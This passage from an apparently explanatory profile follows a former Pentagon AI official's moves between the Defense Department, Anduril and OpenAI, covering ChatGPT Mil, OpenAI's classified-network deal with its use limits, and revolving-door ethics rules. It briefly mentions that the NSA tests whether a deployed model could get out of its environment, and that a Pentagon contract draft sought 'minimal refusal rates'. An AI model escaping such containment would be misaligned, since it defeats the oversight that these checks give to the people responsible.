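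The CDAO lost standing too when Feinberg moved it under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief in August 2025, so that it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion" and quotes Shanahan, Maven's former director, who thought the military would take the move as a sign that AI wasn't a priority. Supporters argued that it would bring research and deployment closer together. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the wider reorganisation had given the office an opportunity "to move much more quickly".

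## What has he done at Anduril and OpenAI?

Anduril makes drones, surveillance towers, underwater vehicles and missiles, many of which can do much of their work without a human operator. It also makes Lattice, software that combines data from many sensors and lets one person direct several machines. Larson has worked there twice, in different jobs.

### Two periods at Anduril

Before he returned to Maven in 2021, Larson was Anduril's senior director for joint all-domain command and control, surveillance and battle management. Battle management means deciding which unit or weapon should deal with which threat. The title roughly describes what Lattice is for, but no public source names a product or contract he worked on.

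His second period began after he left the CDAO on 1 February 2024. By 9 April he was senior vice president and chief of staff, according to *Ep 48. Frontiers of Conflict* (2024), a podcast episode from Second Front, a company that helps software firms get onto government networks. The published summary says he discussed algorithmic warfare, the pace of technology and policy, and the need for agility in defence. It doesn't give his conclusions, and there is no transcript.

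He must have started on these subjects in his first period, because The AI Conference listed them under his earlier title in 2023, while he was still at the Pentagon. Some later biographies list them under his second job, and he may have returned to them as chief of staff.

Anduril and OpenAI became partners during Larson's second stay at Anduril. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 2024 agreement to combine OpenAI's systems with Anduril's data on drone threats. No public information links the agreement to Larson or to his move to OpenAI the following year.

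### What he runs at OpenAI

Larson joined OpenAI in July 2025, a month after it launched OpenAI for Government. OpenAI (2025) said the new division brought together its existing work for customers such as NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories, and would also offer custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes Larson simply as the head of government sales. Katrina Mulligan leads the division's national security work, and Sasha Baker is OpenAI's head of national security policy. Because they share responsibility for this work, it is risky to credit Larson with every government deal OpenAI has signed since he arrived.

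Wash100, an industry award page, lists a $38 billion cloud agreement with Amazon among Larson's achievements, but says only that OpenAI signed it "during Larson's tenure". It gives better evidence of his involvement in a partnership with the contractor Leidos to bring AI tools to federal agencies, because it quotes him saying that government adoption had to start with trust, security and relevance to an agency's mission.

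### The 2025 pilot

In June 2025, before Larson joined OpenAI, his old office, the CDAO, awarded the company a pilot contract worth up to $200 million, the division's first from the Pentagon. OpenAI's announcement emphasised cyber defence and administration, including health care for military families and the analysis of purchasing data. The Pentagon's notice, quoted by DefenseScoop, covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Only $2 million was due up front, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025).

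The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, released after a lawsuit, about this pilot and similar ones with Google, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies agreed to join officials in simulated exercises, forecast the risks of coming models and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, which meant advising a customer on how to use the kind of product they sell. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its operations, the threats it faced and its future plans for AI.

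### ChatGPT for the military

Larson has spoken more directly about ChatGPT Mil than about any other project. It is a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform that gives its personnel access to commercial generative AI models. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the project on 9 February and listed uses such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts.

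ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, nearly two months later than an OpenAI official had predicted in June. Before a model is added to the platform, a defence agency builds a separate computing environment for it. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The finished system can handle sensitive but unclassified information, and OpenAI does not use the data to train its public models.

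Larson said in a statement to Nextgov that the tool would make unclassified work more efficient. He said OpenAI was combining it with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions". Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they didn't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

It is too early to say how much ChatGPT Mil helps. The platform had 1.7 million users when ChatGPT Mil launched, but they had joined before ChatGPT was available. Many had little choice, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told all personnel to start using the platform immediately (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Navy had made the platform compulsory for this type of AI work.

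Military Times (2026) gives the most impressive example of the platform's use. Nine writers in the 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System, produced a complete order for a military exercise in six weeks. The Pentagon told Congress that this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. But that was in May, before ChatGPT was on the platform, and we can't tell from the example whether the order was any good.

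### The agreement for classified networks

OpenAI's most disputed government deal allows the Pentagon to use its models on classified networks. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached the deal on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use AI for "all lawful purposes".

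The public accounts of the deal don't mention Larson. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Baker, Mulligan and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke about it at a staff meeting that day. Larson may have worked on it as head of the division, but there is no evidence of what he did.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI says it can enforce these limits because the models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems it controls, and its own security-cleared staff are involved.

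The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than the company's summary. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes and forbids the models to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so this clause alone is not an outright ban. OpenAI says later changes in the rules would not weaken the contract, because it refers to the laws and policies in force at signing.

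The cloud restriction probably does more to keep OpenAI's models out of weapons, because a drone that has lost its connection can't use a model in a data centre. But the restriction is less effective against other military uses, and the published wording doesn't appear to stop an officer from asking the model to help choose targets.

The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could be read to allow monitoring with some constraints. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced on 2 March that the models could not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet formally signed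 the new language. The new terms are a real improvement, but words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" still allow dispute over information collected by accident.

Outsiders can check little of this. The Intercept obtained an amendment dated 27 February that lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on oversight of the system.

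Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that another version of the contract asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", even though Altman had told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to override a model's refusal. OpenAI says the passage came from a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Without the complete signed text, it is hard to be sure whether the final contract included the wording, but either way the Pentagon clearly wanted fewer refusals.

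### Cheap access for civilian agencies

OpenAI has also used low prices to get into civilian government. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that each agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025).

The replacement was announced on 10 September 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement running from October 2026 to the end of 2028, with no licence fee and half-price usage. State, local and tribal governments get the same offer, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible. Agencies will pay for what they use, so their bills will grow if the tools become part of their daily work. GSA says there is no minimum spend, so an agency that finds the tools disappointing can stop using them and pay nothing more.

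The official announcement quotes Altman, and neither account mentions Larson. The deal falls within his responsibilities, but his part in negotiating it isn't public.

### What he tells government buyers

Larson's fullest public argument since joining OpenAI is that buyers need more than access to a model. In a February 2026 speech to government contractors, reported in GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Executive*, he said buyers concentrate on what users see and neglect the computing power and data underneath. He said officials often come to him excited about AI but don't have the infrastructure for what they want. That infrastructure matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

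He also warned officials that a commercial product may not be as reliable or safe in sensitive government work as it is elsewhere. He said the agencies that use AI best spend a large part of their budgets on trust and safety as well as on the application itself. GovCon Wire's report names none of these agencies and gives no figures, so his claim is hard to check.

Larson thought most agencies were falling further behind what the models could do. Many still asked about drafting emails and summarising reports, as they had when ChatGPT came out in 2022. He proposed that AI companies and the government work closely together, so that the people building the models would learn about problems that came up in use.

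This would suit OpenAI, which stands to sell more if agencies prepare for more ambitious uses. But he had already listed infrastructure as a need in 2023, when he was a Pentagon official, and Task Force Lima later found that even advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. His tone has changed more. In 2023 he called the benefits of generative AI unproved, but by 2026 he was mostly worried that agencies weren't using it enough.

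In July 2026 he joined the board of Arkenstone Defense. In a statement carried by Intelligence Community News, he predicted that the next generation of defence technology would come from commercial companies working "at venture speed". He added that too many of them underestimate what it takes to become a trusted supplier. OpenAI's experience supports this second point, because even a company with its resources needed more than six months to get ChatGPT onto GenAI.mil. But he has an interest in making the point, because Arkenstone sells help with this problem.

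### Moving between the Pentagon and its suppliers

Larson has moved from industry to the Pentagon and back twice. US law permits this, but it limits what officials can do for past and future employers.

| Stage | What the rules require | What this meant for Larson |
|---|---|---|
| Entering government | Stay out of contracts and similar matters involving an employer of the past year if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality, unless an ethics official allows it | Avoid Anduril's contracts until some time in 2022 at the latest |
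| In office | Stay out of matters that affect one's own finances | Depends on any shares he held |
| Looking for a job | Stay out of matters that affect a company with which one is negotiating | Avoid matters affecting Anduril from the start of any job talks |
| One year after leaving | Senior officials may not contact their former office to seek action for someone else; a separate law restricts lobbying of the Pentagon | Probably applied until 1 February 2025 |
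| Two years after leaving | No representing others to the government on specific matters under one's responsibility in the final year | Applied until 1 February 2026 |
| Permanently | No representing others to the government on specific matters one worked on personally and substantially | Still applies to contracts he handled |

The one-year rule for new officials probably no longer covered Palantir when Larson took over Maven in 2021, because he had worked for other companies since leaving Palantir. The rules on his own finances would still have applied if he had kept Palantir shares, but no public account of his career describes his holdings.

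The rules for former officials mostly restrict contact with the government. They generally allow someone to take a job with a supplier and advise colleagues there in private, although the lobbying law also covers some behind-the-scenes work. Larson could therefore become Anduril's chief of staff within weeks of leaving the CDAO if he stayed within these limits.

The one-year restrictions had ended by the time he joined OpenAI. The CDAO's pilot with OpenAI began after he left government, so the rules on his old contracts wouldn't normally stop him from discussing it with his former office. He is still a Marine reservist, assigned to a staff training programme at Quantico, Virginia. While on duty, he has to stay out of matters that would affect OpenAI's finances.

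None of the articles or biographies describing Larson's moves alleges that he broke these rules. They also don't say which matters he stayed out of or when he began talking to Anduril about returning.

Critics of such moves worry about access, and about officials favouring a company that once employed them or might later. Rogelberg's article is about Dan Driscoll, whom OpenAI hired in November 2026, two months after he resigned as Army secretary. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told her that OpenAI was hiring prominent officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has a related objection to the 2025 contracts. She told The Intercept that letting AI companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

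The first worry could apply to Larson, who oversaw the start of Task Force Lima and now sells the kind of model it recommended buying. But the timing doesn't suggest that he did OpenAI a favour, since the recommendation came ten months after he left and the company won its pilot before hiring him.

The case for such moves is that the Pentagon needs people who understand the technology, and most of them work in industry. Task Force Lima found a shortage of such people. Companies also need employees who understand the government. Arkenstone's chief executive, Peter Dixon, justified Larson's appointment by saying that new technology changes national security only if the government can adopt it. OpenAI says Driscoll will help its teams understand what security institutions need. Both companies have an interest in defending their hires, but they do need people with this knowledge.

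This argument supports bringing experts into government more than it supports letting them leave quickly to work for its suppliers. Banning them from working for suppliers would go too far, because many people with Larson's skills would then refuse to join the government. A milder option would be to extend the ban on contacting the Pentagon from one year to two. A two-year ban would have covered his first seven months at OpenAI and ended just before the agreements of February 2026.
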